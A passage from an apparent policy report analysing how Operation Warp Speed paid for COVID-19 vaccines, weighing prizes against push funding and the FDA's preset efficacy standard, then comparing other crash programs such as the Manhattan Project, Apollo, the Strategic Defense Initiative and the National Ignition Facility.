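With *s* at 85 percent, the buyer pays $4.25 billion up front. Each firm has only $150 million of its own money at risk, so a prize of $1.5 billion is enough to attract the weakest firm. An average of 1.5 firms win it, so the buyer expects to pay another $2.25 billion, for a total of $6.5 billion. Prizes make up more than a third of that total, although they cover only the 15 percent of the firms' costs that the buyer did not pay up front.

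The weakest firm accounts for much of the cost of a pure prize. A $5 billion prize would attract the other four firms, at an expected cost of $7 billion. Attracting the weakest firm as well would add $8 billion to the expected cost. If the firms' results are independent, this would raise the chance of at least one working vaccine from 83.2 to 84.9 percent. In a bad enough pandemic, that could be worth $8 billion, since a gain of 1.7 percentage points is worth about $17 billion if a vaccine would prevent $1 trillion of harm. But push funding, which covers the firm's costs directly, would achieve the same gain for $1 billion.

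### What happens if the test is wrong?

D'Souza and Snyder's example assumes that only working vaccines win the prize. Suppose instead, in an illustration that is not theirs, that the prize stays at $10 billion but 20 percent of failed vaccines also pass the test. On average, 3.5 of the five firms fail, so an average of 0.7 failed vaccines pass. The buyer then expects to pay $7 billion for vaccines that do not work, on top of $15 billion for those that do, so almost a third of the prize money goes to failures.

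A faulty test also attracts firms with no chance of making a working vaccine, because they can spend $1 billion and expect to collect $2 billion. Each such firm adds $2 billion to the buyer's expected bill. Some honest firms would also make more money by faking a vaccine. The firm with a 10 percent chance of success now has a 28 percent chance of passing, since its vaccine might pass even if it doesn't work, and its expected profit is $1.8 billion. If it could produce a convincing fake for $100 million, its expected profit would be $1.9 billion.

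With these figures, the test deters hopeless firms only if it passes fewer than one in ten of them. The FDA's test was much stricter, since a vaccine with 30 percent efficacy had at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. At that error rate, a hopeless firm would spend $1 billion and expect to collect $250 million, and the buyer would expect to waste less than $900 million on the original five. A buyer that knew its test was lax could also offer a smaller prize, but the test would still pass just as many failures.

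A bad test wastes less prize money under the 85/15 mixture. The prize is only $1.5 billion, so if 20 percent of failures pass, the expected waste falls from $7 billion to about $1 billion. But a hopeless firm would still want to join, because it would risk $150 million for an expected $300 million in prize money. Each such firm would cost the buyer an expected $1.15 billion, most of it up front. A government that relies on push funding can tolerate a less accurate test of the product, but it needs to be better at choosing firms.

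### What a contract leaves out

A test can also be accurate and still miss something the buyer wants. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If the tasks compete for a worker's time, paying more for the measured ones draws effort away from the others. For example, paying teachers for their students' test scores may raise the scores but leave the students less curious.

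In a simple version of their model, where the worker does not mind risk, the best payment for measured work is its value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose delivering a dose a month sooner is worth $20 to the buyer, but the hurry displaces $15 worth of care that nobody can measure. The best bonus for speed is then $5. If the hurry displaces $25 worth of care, the buyer should offer no bonus, even though it can measure speed perfectly and wants more of it.

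Strong incentives were safer for vaccines than for many other products because the FDA's test was hard to pass without making a good vaccine. The trials counted people who fell ill, which is close to what the buyer cared about. Companies could not easily trade safety for efficacy, since the FDA judged both, as well as manufacturing.

The test still had gaps. Pfizer would earn the same $19.50 whether its vaccine protected people for six months or six years, and the contract offered no extra money for a vaccine that would keep working as the virus mutated. D'Souza and Snyder note that OWS did not pursue variant-resistant vaccines, although officials knew that mutations might cause new waves of deaths. They tentatively defend this decision because a more ambitious target could have delayed the first doses or led to complete failure. They also cite simulations in which stretching the supply with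 smaller doses could have saved lives, even if those doses were considerably less effective. The gaps therefore partly reflected officials' priorities, and not just a failure of measurement.

A fixed price can also reward a contractor for lowering quality. In 1997 Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny compared private contractors with government employees in cases where a contract cannot specify every aspect of quality. A contractor on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to cut costs, even in ways that damage quality the contract does not cover. A government employee gains less from cutting corners but also has less reason to find improvements. The economists concluded that contracting out is most dangerous where cutting costs can do serious harm that a contract cannot prevent. It is more attractive where innovation matters a lot, or where competition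 discourages contractors from lowering quality. Their main example was prisons, where it is hard to write down how well guards should be trained or when they should use force.

Pfizer and Moderna both had fixed prices, so they would keep any savings on production. But both contracts required them to follow the federal rules on good manufacturing practice, which govern how companies make, test and store drugs. The FDA enforces these rules by inspecting factories. Drug regulators had spent decades working out how a careless manufacturer might spoil a vaccine, so the Army did not have to. The June 2020 standard was a small addition to a large body of existing rules.

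Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what happens in every situation. No contract does, so it matters who has the power to decide when something unexpected happens. Moderna's contract gave the government some of that power. If the company applied for authorization and then stopped making the vaccine for commercial reasons or prepared to file for bankruptcy, the government could demand a free license and have another manufacturer take over. It had no such right if Moderna stopped because the vaccine had failed in trials or had serious safety problems. Pfizer, which had taken no government money for development, gave no license to its inventions.

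### Why pull funding needs a target product profile

Under pull funding, a company spends its own money before the buyer has anything to inspect. It needs to know that the buyer will not later reject a good product, or threaten to reject it to push down the price. A target product profile gives the company some protection by setting out the requirements in advance.

A vague profile makes pull funding worse value. Suppose the firm with a 10 percent chance of success thinks the buyer will refuse half of all working vaccines. Its chance of payment falls to 5 percent, so it needs a prize of $20 billion instead of $10 billion. If the buyer does refuse half, it still expects to pay $15 billion in total but gets half as many vaccines. A vague profile can also force the buyer to pay for a product that fits the wording of the contract but is useless.

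Officials could write most of the profile for a COVID-19 vaccine in advance. D'Souza and Snyder argue that this is possible only when the underlying science is fairly mature. They use the technology readiness scale from the Defense Department and NASA, which runs from 1 for basic research to 9 for technology in use. At the bottom of the scale, people may not know enough to say what the product should be like, while a product near the top hardly needs a crash program. Just before the pandemic, mRNA vaccines were at about 6 or 7.

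The contracts also contained design specifications that came from the companies and that no government would have asked for. Pfizer expected to supply a vaccine that had to be kept frozen at −80°C and diluted before use. Moderna's contract was for a single vaccine, mRNA-1273, in ten-dose vials. The government could accept each company's design because it had a separate way to find out whether the vaccine worked. It then had to adapt to the designs, for example by planning deliveries around Pfizer's freezing requirements.

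### What push funding needs instead of a test

A government that pays for work does not need a test of the finished product, but it needs some other protection against waste. D'Souza and Snyder describe two ways it can lose money. If it cannot identify serious developers, it may fund researchers' pet projects and overlook better ones. And a company that expects the government to cover its costs may exaggerate them or charge the program for expenses from other parts of its business. Tying payments to audited costs limits the exaggeration. Leaving the company with about 15 percent of its costs at risk gives it a reason not to take on a hopeless project.

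The Moderna and AstraZeneca contracts relied more on milestones than on audited costs. AstraZeneca had to keep records that federal auditors could examine for up to three years after the agreement ended, but its payments were fixed sums, so it kept any money left over after reaching a milestone.

A milestone payment is a small prize for an intermediate step, so it needs its own test, which can be much simpler than the final one. AstraZeneca could show that it had made a proper batch with a laboratory certificate, and that it had filled its trial with a list of participants. The government also had to know that these were the right steps, and it did, because vaccine developers already knew that they would need consistent batches, a large trial and a license application. Without that knowledge, a funder could pay for many completed milestones and get no closer to its goal.

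Officials also watched the push-funded companies more closely. Moderna had to be available for a daily check-in, send monthly technical reports, and get permission to replace key staff. AstraZeneca had weekly calls with officials, who could place a representative in its factories. Pfizer sent weekly production figures but had far fewer obligations. This pattern is expected if a buyer supervises most closely where its own money is at risk. But Pfizer was also a large company that could do without the government's development money, so its bargaining power may explain some of the difference. D'Souza and Snyder presume that Pfizer refused the money to keep the government from making claims on its intellectual property.

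Push funding is especially useful when speed matters, because the government can pay a company to build a factory early. With pull funding, it has to offer a bonus for meeting a deadline or charge a penalty for missing one, and a company may miss a deadline for reasons beyond its control. Moderna, for example, accepted its January deadline in August, two months before the FDA published the two-month follow-up rule. Its $300 million bonus was also tiny compared with the value of speed. D'Souza and Snyder cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States $26 billion a day, which is more than $300 million every 20 minutes. Most companies would not have risked a penalty as large as the cost of delay.

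Even with audits, milestones and supervision, a funder still relies on the developer's competence and honesty. The government had some grounds for trust in 2020. NIH scientists had helped to develop Moderna's vaccine. AstraZeneca's came from the University of Oxford, whose researchers had already given more than 320 volunteers other vaccines based on the same altered virus, with no safety concerns. That record made AstraZeneca's vaccine reasonable to fund, but it did not show whether the vaccine would prevent COVID-19, so officials paid for a trial to find out.

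## How much did the preset standard contribute to the vaccine program's success?

The evidence on how much the standard helped is indirect, because every vaccine in OWS faced the same requirements and no one can observe how the program would have gone without the FDA's guidance. On balance the standard did help, mainly by making the results believable. It probably contributed less to the program's speed than funding, earlier research and a high rate of infection did.

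### The case for the standard

In November 2022, the Federation of American Scientists (a policy research group) and two other organizations held a conference with former OWS leaders, agency officials, congressional staff and vaccine companies. Robertson and Wu based their advice on notes from the conference. They recommend using the OWS approach again only if most of the people involved, including the relevant public, federal leaders and companies, agree on an urgent and specific goal, and the basic research already exists. They suggest a technology readiness level of at least 5, meaning the technology has worked in a laboratory as part of a partly or fully integrated system.

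Neither condition is a success criterion. Robertson and Wu want leaders to communicate their standards for success and to set criteria for moving between stages of a program, but they treat this as part of running a program well. Their evidence also comes largely from people explaining their own success.

D'Souza and Snyder give the standard more credit. One of their five conditions for a crash program is a well-defined technological goal, and they argue in an early draft of their paper that the FDA made its expectations fully transparent by putting standardized endpoints in its guidance. A company that knows what evidence the regulator wants is less likely to run the wrong trial. But they call the program's enormous budget perhaps its single key feature, because most of the others depended on it.

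### How could a standard save time?

Pfizer was the only company that raced to meet the standard because it would earn nothing otherwise (see "How can a contract pay for something that does not exist yet?"). But a standard could also save time in ways that have little to do with who pays for failure.

The preset standard could have contributed by making trials comparable. If the FDA tells every company what counts as a case, it does not have to settle the question with each of them separately. This benefit did not depend on how companies were paid, and most would receive money whether or not the FDA authorized their vaccines. But that money also gave officials another way to get comparable trials. In BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021), Slaoui said that OWS had taken 80 or 100 percent of the financial risk for five companies, helped to define their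 endpoints and had the final say on their trials. Officials with that much control could have imposed common endpoints without publishing any. They did not have that control over Pfizer, so the published guidance probably mattered more for its trial.

A known target might also encourage companies to manufacture early. This is plausible for Pfizer, which was spending its own money and needed to judge its chance of selling the doses. For the other companies, public money is a simpler explanation. GAO found that five of the six companies had started commercial-scale manufacturing by January 2021, when only two had an authorized vaccine. The standard also gave factories no design to work from, because it left each vaccine's contents to the company.

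The standard also helped in deciding when to stop a trial, and this too did not depend on the payment terms. Once a trial had recorded enough cases and passed, it was hard to argue for another year of testing. But companies would have fixed the number of cases in advance anyway, because that is ordinary statistical practice, and they chose the numbers themselves.

The standard's effect on public trust is harder to assess. *Economic evaluation of vaccination against COVID‐19* cites research in which people were more willing to accept a vaccine with higher efficacy but less certain about one with only an emergency use authorization (EUA). A published standard may have reassured some people, while the word "emergency" may have worried others. Trust affects how many people get vaccinated more than how fast a company can develop the vaccine.

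The standard's timing also limits how much of the program's success it can explain. Clinical trials had begun by the end of March 2020, three months before the FDA published its figures. OWS chose vaccines using separate criteria, which were success criteria of a sort but concerned schedules and manufacturing as much as efficacy. According to GAO, a vaccine needed promising early data, the potential to start a large trial between July and November 2020 and report results by mid-2021, and a manufacturing process that could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

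### Other explanations

Earlier research may be the strongest alternative explanation for the program's success. D'Souza and Snyder point to a decade of publicly funded work on coronavirus biology, mRNA delivery and protein stabilization, and they doubt that OWS could have moved so fast without it. The companies' accounts support this view. All six told GAO that experience with the same technology had helped with steps they would normally take separately for each vaccine. One relied on more than ten animal safety studies of earlier vaccines instead of running new ones before going ahead.

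The FDA's June guidance also saved time by letting companies rely on what they had learned from similar products. This saving did not depend on the 50 percent figure. Companies also overlapped their trial phases. One told GAO that it took three weeks to review its data and start moving to a large trial, a step that might normally take six months.

The program's funding allowed it to do many things at once, including manufacturing vaccines before approval. D'Souza and Snyder cite an estimate that having the program's manufacturing capacity three months sooner would be worth $390 billion to the United States. *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the government had to depart from its usual ways of working. These explanations overlap, because a large budget does little to speed up a program if officials take a year to sign a contract.

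#### Infections

High infection rates also shortened the trials. If a trial has *n* people in each group, a yearly rate of disease *r* in the placebo group and a vaccine of efficacy VE, the time in years to record *N* cases is roughly:

*N* ÷ [*n* × *r* × (2 − VE)]

Pfizer's planning figures were about 22,000 people in each group, a yearly case rate of 1.3 percent without the vaccine, and an efficacy of 60 percent. At those figures, the trial would record about 400 cases a year and reach the planned 164 in about five months. A more effective vaccine makes the wait longer, because fewer vaccinated people fall ill. At 95 percent efficacy, the 170 cases in Pfizer's final analysis should have taken almost seven months.

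But the first large trials began on July 27, and the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, only four and a half months later. That interval included the weeks between doses, when cases did not count. The disease must therefore have been much more common among participants than Pfizer had assumed. If it had been half as common as assumed, the company would have needed more than a year to reach 170 cases, even with a clear definition of a case from the FDA.

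Researchers elsewhere also ran short of cases. *External control arms* describes a survey of early randomized COVID-19 trials in which investigators gave reasons for discontinuing 14 of them. They cited falling case numbers for eight.

#### A varied portfolio

OWS also backed several technologies. In D'Souza and Snyder's example, three of the four vaccines were inactivated, meaning that they contained killed virus. Shared failures lowered the chance of at least one success from about 75 to 63 percent, and swapping one of the three for an mRNA vaccine raised it to 66 percent. (Without rounding each vaccine's chance to 29 percent, the first figure is 74.3 percent.)

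The model behind these numbers accounts for the possibility that no vaccine works against the virus, that one technology fails, or that a single product fails. The table adds vaccines in order of how much each raises the chance of at least one success.

| Vaccine added | Its own chance of success | Gain in percentage points | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactivated | 28.8% | 28.8 | 28.8% |
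| Viral vector | 28.8% | 19.6 | 48.4% |
| mRNA | 21.6% | 10.0 | 58.4% |
| Second inactivated | 28.8% | 7.4 | 65.8% |
| Protein | 18.4% | 5.0 | 70.8% |
| Second protein | 18.4% | 3.7 | 74.5% |
| Twentieth vaccine (protein) | 13.2% | 0.2 | 87.3% |

The second inactivated vaccine adds only 7.4 points, compared with about 12 if its failure were independent of the others, because whatever makes the first inactivated vaccine fail may also make the second fail. These estimates are not for the six OWS vaccines, none of which was inactivated. Some experts thought mRNA's chance of success was close to zero and would have built a different portfolio.

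A varied portfolio is only useful if someone can tell which vaccines work. That requires a fair trial of each one, ideally judged in the same way whatever the technology, but the regulator does not strictly need to publish a pass mark beforehand.

### Six vaccines, one standard

The same requirements applied to all six OWS vaccines, but the results were very different. By late January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had emergency use authorizations. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax were in large trials, though Novavax had not finished scaling up its manufacturing process. Sanofi and GSK had not yet started a large trial. The FDA eventually authorized four of the six vaccines, the last being Novavax's in July 2022, but never authorized AstraZeneca's or Sanofi and GSK's.

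So a clear standard did not guarantee quick success, or any success. Comparing the six companies cannot show whether the standard helped, because all of them had it. The lack of an American EUA also does not prove that a vaccine was bad, since Britain authorized AstraZeneca's in December 2020.

The two slowest vaccines used proteins, the only one of the three technologies with a long record in licensed vaccines. Established research alone therefore does not explain which vaccines came first. The mRNA vaccines had less of a track record, but companies could adapt the technology to a new virus quickly.

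The standard helped least with production, where OWS fell furthest short. By the end of January, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 32 percent of what those with EUAs had promised to deliver by the end of March. GAO blamed shortages of factory space, materials and trained workers. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually arrived within a week.

### COVID-19 tests

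The government's program for COVID-19 tests, NIH's Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx), had a less settled standard. RADx started with $1.5 billion and used only push funding. It put proposals through a week of intensive review, then a month of validation, before it supported clinical testing, manufacturing and applications to the FDA.

The FDA gave guidance on home tests, but D'Souza and Snyder's draft describes continuing uncertainty about how companies should validate them, and no clear route to approval for a single test that could detect several diseases. The FDA also weighed the benefits to the person taking the test against the risks to that person, such as a false positive, and gave no credit for a test's help in showing who was infectious. RADx had to set up a go-between to help companies deal with the agency.

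RADx still contributed to emergency use authorizations for 32 products and to more than 840 million tests. This is good evidence that a crash program can produce useful products without a fully clear standard. It is weaker evidence about vaccines, because a company can check a test against samples from people whose infection status it already knows, which is much easier than waiting for thousands of healthy volunteers to be exposed to a virus.

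The uncertainty did cause harm. Lucira, which had a combined home test for flu and COVID-19, filed for bankruptcy around the time the FDA authorized the test, and cited the long wait as one cause. The United States was also slower than some other countries to get combined home tests. D'Souza and Snyder blame the culture at the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention more than any technical obstacle.

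### Treatments

The record on treatments is better evidence for the value of common standards. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), a report on a workshop held at the FDA's request, found that very few early trials could give doctors a usable answer. Companies with drugs to prevent COVID-19 or treat mild cases did not know at what stage of the disease to test them or how officials would assess them. Workshop participants wanted a clear path with relevant endpoints for the next emergency.

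Many COVID-19 treatment trials were far too small to show whether a drug prevented deaths. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* found a median target of 100 participants. If half received the drug and 2 percent of untreated patients died, researchers would expect one death in the comparison group. A trial of that size could not show that the drug saved lives, even if it prevented every death. Experts agreed on core sets of outcomes to measure only after the first wave had passed in the northern hemisphere.

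Slaoui told BioCentury that there had been more than 400 treatment trials, most without controls. The claim about controls looks exaggerated. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* examined 500 trials, mostly of treatments, and found that 84.6 percent were randomized. Small size and slow progress were bigger problems, and only 54 of the 500 had finished within six months.

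Better endpoints alone would not have fixed this. The NIH-led ACTIV partnership wrote shared trial plans so that researchers could test several drugs against one comparison group. Slaoui liked the idea but said it took "forever" to set up, because each ethics board had to agree and each change of drug needed new approvals. The vaccine trials had central control and more money as well as common endpoints, so the standard cannot explain all of the difference.

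The lack of a settled standard did not always slow authorization. By November 2020, the FDA had issued emergency use authorizations for four treatments. One was hydroxychloroquine, whose authorization it had already revoked, and another was blood plasma, whose benefits its commissioner had exaggerated. A vague standard can make it easier to authorize a product quickly, but the authorization is then weaker evidence that the product works.

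### Project NextGen

The Biden administration launched Project NextGen, the successor to OWS, in April 2023. The project had a budget of $5 billion for better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and had awarded about $2 billion by the time of D'Souza and Snyder's 2024 draft. The new vaccines were meant to protect people for longer and reduce transmission.

Those aims are harder to test than protection against illness. Lasting protection takes a long time to demonstrate, and to measure transmission, researchers have to find out whom participants infect. Six months after NextGen began, the FDA also withdrew its fixed 50 and 30 percent figures, which OWS companies had worked with, and asked each developer to justify its own.

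NextGen mostly gave traditional awards instead of promising to buy successful vaccines, although it set aside $100 million for two prize competitions for vaccine patches. D'Souza and Snyder thought its targets were clear but worried that its scope was too broad for its resources. Some of the underlying research later lost political support, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ended nearly $500 million in federal funding for mRNA vaccine research. Madad strongly criticized that decision in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*.

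Progress across the field has been much slower than in 2020. In June 2026, *More Trials Recruiting and Other NextGen Covid Vaccine News* (Bastian, 2026) tracked nine next-generation vaccines moving into mid- or late-stage trials, whether or not NextGen had funded them. A less definite standard may be one reason for the slower pace, but developers also had less money, less urgency and no huge government order waiting for them. Because of these other differences, NextGen is weak evidence about the effect of the standard by itself.

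### Was the standard necessary?

If the FDA had published no figures in June 2020, companies would still have needed to convince the agency that their vaccines worked, and OWS could still have insisted on common endpoints in the trials it paid for. Pfizer's payment would still have depended on authorization. The first two vaccines worked so well that they would have passed any standard the FDA was likely to choose. The published figures were helpful but probably not necessary. A trustworthy way to find out whether a vaccine worked was much closer to necessary, because without one OWS could have bought hundreds of millions of useless doses.

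The exact pass mark would have mattered far more for a mediocre vaccine. If Pfizer's 164 planned cases had split into 58 in the vaccine group and 106 in the placebo group, its efficacy would have been about 45 percent. Some officials would have wanted to authorize it because thousands of people were dying every week and the president had promised a vaccine. The FDA could have cited its published standard as a reason to refuse.

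## Have other crash programs succeeded without a clear test?

The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years, although nobody could have written a specification for one at the start. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program of the 1980s, had published criteria for success but never met them. So a clear test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a crash program to succeed. A test matters most when the state pays for results. A state that directs the work itself can start with a goal and decide what counts as success as it learns.

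### The argument for clear criteria

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson made the broadest case for clear criteria in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes*, published in Nature in December 2008. They wanted to predict when research spending would bring rapid progress on a social problem. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes their three rules:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution.
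2. People must be able to assess its effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
3. The research should improve a standardized technical core that already exists.

Vaccines satisfy all three. A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Its benefits are hard to dispute, and researchers have been improving the same basic technique for two centuries. Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccines with the teaching of reading, where no method has won lasting acceptance and they see no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective over a century.

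Clear criteria also help people cooperate when nobody is in charge. Doctors, parents, school districts, insurers and regulators can all support vaccination because they can see that it works. If a problem doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson would not expect a research program to solve it in the short or medium term, and they think governments should describe such a program as basic research. *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns against treating vaccines as a model for other uses of science in policy, because few fields have such a clear measure of performance.

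The rules work better as a guide than as a law. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz conclude in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Their counterexample is Alessandro Volta's electric battery, which came from a chance result, with no body of theory behind it and no standard technique to improve. But the battery breaks only the first and third rules. Anyone could tell whether it produced a current, so the example does not show that a technology can advance without clear criteria.

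Almudi and colleagues propose using the rules to choose among technologies. Experts score each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and the funder combines the scores so that a zero on any rule gives a zero overall. Multiplying the scores is one formula that meets their conditions. It would give only 0.16 to a technology that scores 0.9 for cause and effect, 0.9 for its technical core and 0.2 for clear criteria. A funder that penalized a weak test this severely might not have chosen the Manhattan Project.

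*Technology policy and global warming*, a 2010 essay by Mowery, Nelson and Martin, argues that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were unusual and are bad models for climate policy. Federal agencies designed, funded and managed both programs to reach a specific technical solution, and the government was in effect the only customer. By contrast, power companies, drivers and dairy farmers around the world have to choose low-carbon technologies over existing equipment that is often cheaper and more reliable at first.

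A single customer can settle disagreements about success by deciding what it wants. When thousands of customers each make that decision, an agency can meet its own target and still have a product that nobody uses.

### Six programs compared

The six programs in the table range from a three-year weapons project to a campaign against cancer that is still going on.

| Program | Stated goal | Test | Who judged | How developers were paid | Result |
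|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1945 | An atomic bomb, before Germany had one | A nuclear explosion, with no set design | The Army and its scientists | Costs, often with a fixed fee | Success in July 1945 |
| Apollo, 1961–1972 | A person on the Moon and safely home by the end of 1969 | Same as the goal | NASA, in public view | Mostly costs plus a fee | Success in July 1969 |
| War on cancer, from 1971 | The conquest of cancer | None at first; later, half the death rate by 2000 | The National Cancer Institute and outside researchers | Research grants and contracts | Target missed; death rate falling since 1991 |
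| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1993 | To make nuclear missiles obsolete | Effective, able to survive attack, and cheaper to expand than the missiles it faced | The administration and Congress | Research contracts | No system met the criteria |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1995 | Intelligent computers for the 1990s | A speed target, but none for most of the wider aims | Japan's trade ministry, with invited researchers | Government research budget | Speed target met; wider aims mostly missed |
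| National Ignition Facility, from 1997 | Fusion ignition in a laboratory | More energy from fusion than the lasers delivered | The Energy Department and outside reviewers | The laboratory's costs plus a fee | Success in December 2022, ten years late |

All six programs relied mainly on push funding, which pays for work rather than results. They can therefore show whether a program funded that way needs a test, but they are poor evidence about programs that pay for results. The reasoning about contracts in "How can a contract pay for something that does not exist yet?" is better evidence for those.

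### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project had an obvious final test, which was whether the bomb produced a nuclear explosion, but it did not have a target product profile. When Robert Serber lectured to new arrivals at the Los Alamos laboratory in April 1943, he described the project's goal as a practical military weapon that released energy through a fast chain reaction in one or more materials known to undergo fission. That left open the weapon's material, its size and how to set it off.

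The Army funded several methods of producing bomb material at the same time. An atomic bomb needed either plutonium or uranium rich in a rare isotope, uranium-235, and nobody had produced either on an industrial scale. As D'Souza and Snyder note, the project tried three ways of enriching uranium: magnetic fields, gaseous diffusion and liquid thermal diffusion. By 1945 the three plants worked in sequence, with thermal diffusion enriching the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriching it further and the magnetic plant completing the enrichment. A prize for the best enrichment method would have rewarded only one plant, but the fastest route turned out to be a combination of all three.

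The design of the bomb also changed during the project. Los Alamos had planned a plutonium bomb that would fire one piece of the metal into another, as in a gun. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium made in reactors gave off so many neutrons that the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. They abandoned the plutonium gun that July and reorganized the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. A company with a fixed contract for a plutonium gun would have had to renegotiate it or deliver a useless weapon. DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors, worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, so the Army could change the plans without arguing over who would lose money.

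The final test, the Trinity explosion of July 16, 1945, covered only the implosion design. The Army dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later without a full test, because the scientists were confident in its simpler gun design and had little uranium to spare. No outside judge had to agree that either bomb worked.

The project did have smaller tests along the way. Scientists could measure how enriched a sample of uranium was, and in December 1942 a reactor in Chicago showed that a chain reaction could sustain itself. The Army could tell from these results which lines of work deserved more money. The project could do without a complete specification partly because scientists had good physical measurements of its progress.

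Apollo had the clearest criterion of the six. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth by the end of the decade. By then the United States had put one person in space, for fifteen minutes. Kennedy specified the outcome and the deadline but left the method open. NASA compared flying a huge rocket straight to the Moon, assembling a spacecraft in Earth orbit, and sending a small lander down from lunar orbit. It chose the lander in 1962.

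NASA did not offer a prize for meeting Kennedy's criterion, though it looks like an ideal functional specification for one. The agency chose the method itself, divided the work among contractors and covered most of their costs. To compete for a prize, a company would have had to risk billions of dollars on a single customer that might lose interest, and no contractor could have built the whole system alone. So a clear test was not enough to make pull funding practical. But because of the criterion, NASA could not have declared victory after a flight around the Moon.

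For both programs, the product was nearly the same thing as the goal. Once Apollo 11's crew had returned, nothing else had to happen for the program to have succeeded. By contrast, working vaccines did not end the pandemic. Money also helped. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put the cost of each program at about 0.4 percent of the American economy a year, in the course of arguing that an AI program should resemble Apollo. (For that proposal and its rivals, see "Can the state set a test without deciding what gets built?")

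### A clear test that took ten extra years

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a pellet of hydrogen fuel. Its scientists wanted to compress the fuel until its atoms fused and the reaction heated itself. The government built the facility mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them.

The usual test of ignition was whether the fusion reaction released more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. The laboratory finished the machine in 2009, several years late and at roughly three times its original estimated cost. It then ran a campaign to reach ignition by the end of September 2012, but failed. Computer models had predicted much better results than the experiments produced.

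On December 5, 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, a ratio of about 1.5. The definition had made it clear when the laboratory had failed and when it had succeeded, but not how to compress a pellet evenly, which took another decade of small changes to the targets and the laser pulses.

Even this definition was open to some argument. In August 2021 the fuel released about 1.35 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser light, which failed the energy test. The scientists argued that the fuel had still ignited in a physical sense, because the reaction heated itself faster than it lost energy. A power company would reject both definitions, because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the successful shot in 2022, almost a hundred times what the fuel released. The Energy Department could call that shot a success because it was paying for an experiment,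 not a power station.

With pull funding, a private company would have had to finance ten unplanned years before receiving any money. Push funding let Congress keep paying, though it had to decide every year whether the scientists were making progress or only asking for more time.

### Criteria that nobody could measure

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the goal of the Strategic Defense Initiative when he asked scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, set out criteria two years later. A defense had to be effective, able to survive an attack on itself, and cost-effective at the margin, meaning that expanding it cost less than it cost the Soviet Union to overcome the expansion. The administration adopted the criteria, and in 1985 Congress wrote the requirements on survival and cost into law as conditions for deployment.

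The cost criterion could rule out a defense even if it stopped every warhead in a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra warhead costs the attacker $5 million and stopping it costs the defender $8 million. An attacker who spends $5 billion can add 1,000 warheads, and the defender must spend $8 billion to keep up. Such a defense is a bad purchase because it gives the attacker a reason to start an arms race that the defender will lose. If stopping a warhead cost $3 million, the attacker would have no reason to start that race.

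These criteria were clear in principle but very hard to apply. Nitze gave no figure for effectiveness. No one could stage an attack by thousands of missiles to see how many got through, and the cost comparison depended on how Soviet engineers would respond, for example with cheap decoys. A vaccine trial, by contrast, could measure efficacy because the virus was already infecting people.

A panel of the American Physical Society reported in 1987 that the proposed laser and particle-beam weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defense. The government spent roughly $30 billion before the Clinton administration ended the program in 1993 and turned to defenses against shorter-range missiles.

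Nitze's criteria may still have been useful, because they gave Congress and skeptical officials a respectable reason to oppose deploying a system that would not work. The FDA's guidance later helped officials resist authorizing a vaccine too early in much the same way. Some of the program's supporters judge it by a different standard and credit it with pushing the Soviet Union toward arms control. Whether or not it had that effect, no one had written it down as the aim.

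### The war on cancer

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Supporters had compared conquering cancer to splitting the atom and reaching the Moon, and some hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial. The act gave the National Cancer Institute more money and independence but did not define what would count as success.

Researchers later proposed several measures, and their results conflicted. Five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis, was rising, but it can rise without anyone living longer. A patient diagnosed at 67 who dies at 70 counts as a failure, but if a new scan had found the same cancer at 64, the patient would count as a survivor despite still dying at 70. In 1986 the biostatistician John Bailar and Elaine Smith argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that the death rate, adjusted for the aging of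 the population, was a better measure. That rate had risen, and they concluded that the country was losing the war on cancer.

The National Cancer Institute had by then set its own target of halving the cancer death rate by 2000, which it missed by a wide margin. The rate began to fall after 1991 and had dropped by about a third by the early 2020s, with much of the decline due to people giving up smoking. Treatments for childhood leukemia and testicular cancer had meanwhile improved greatly.

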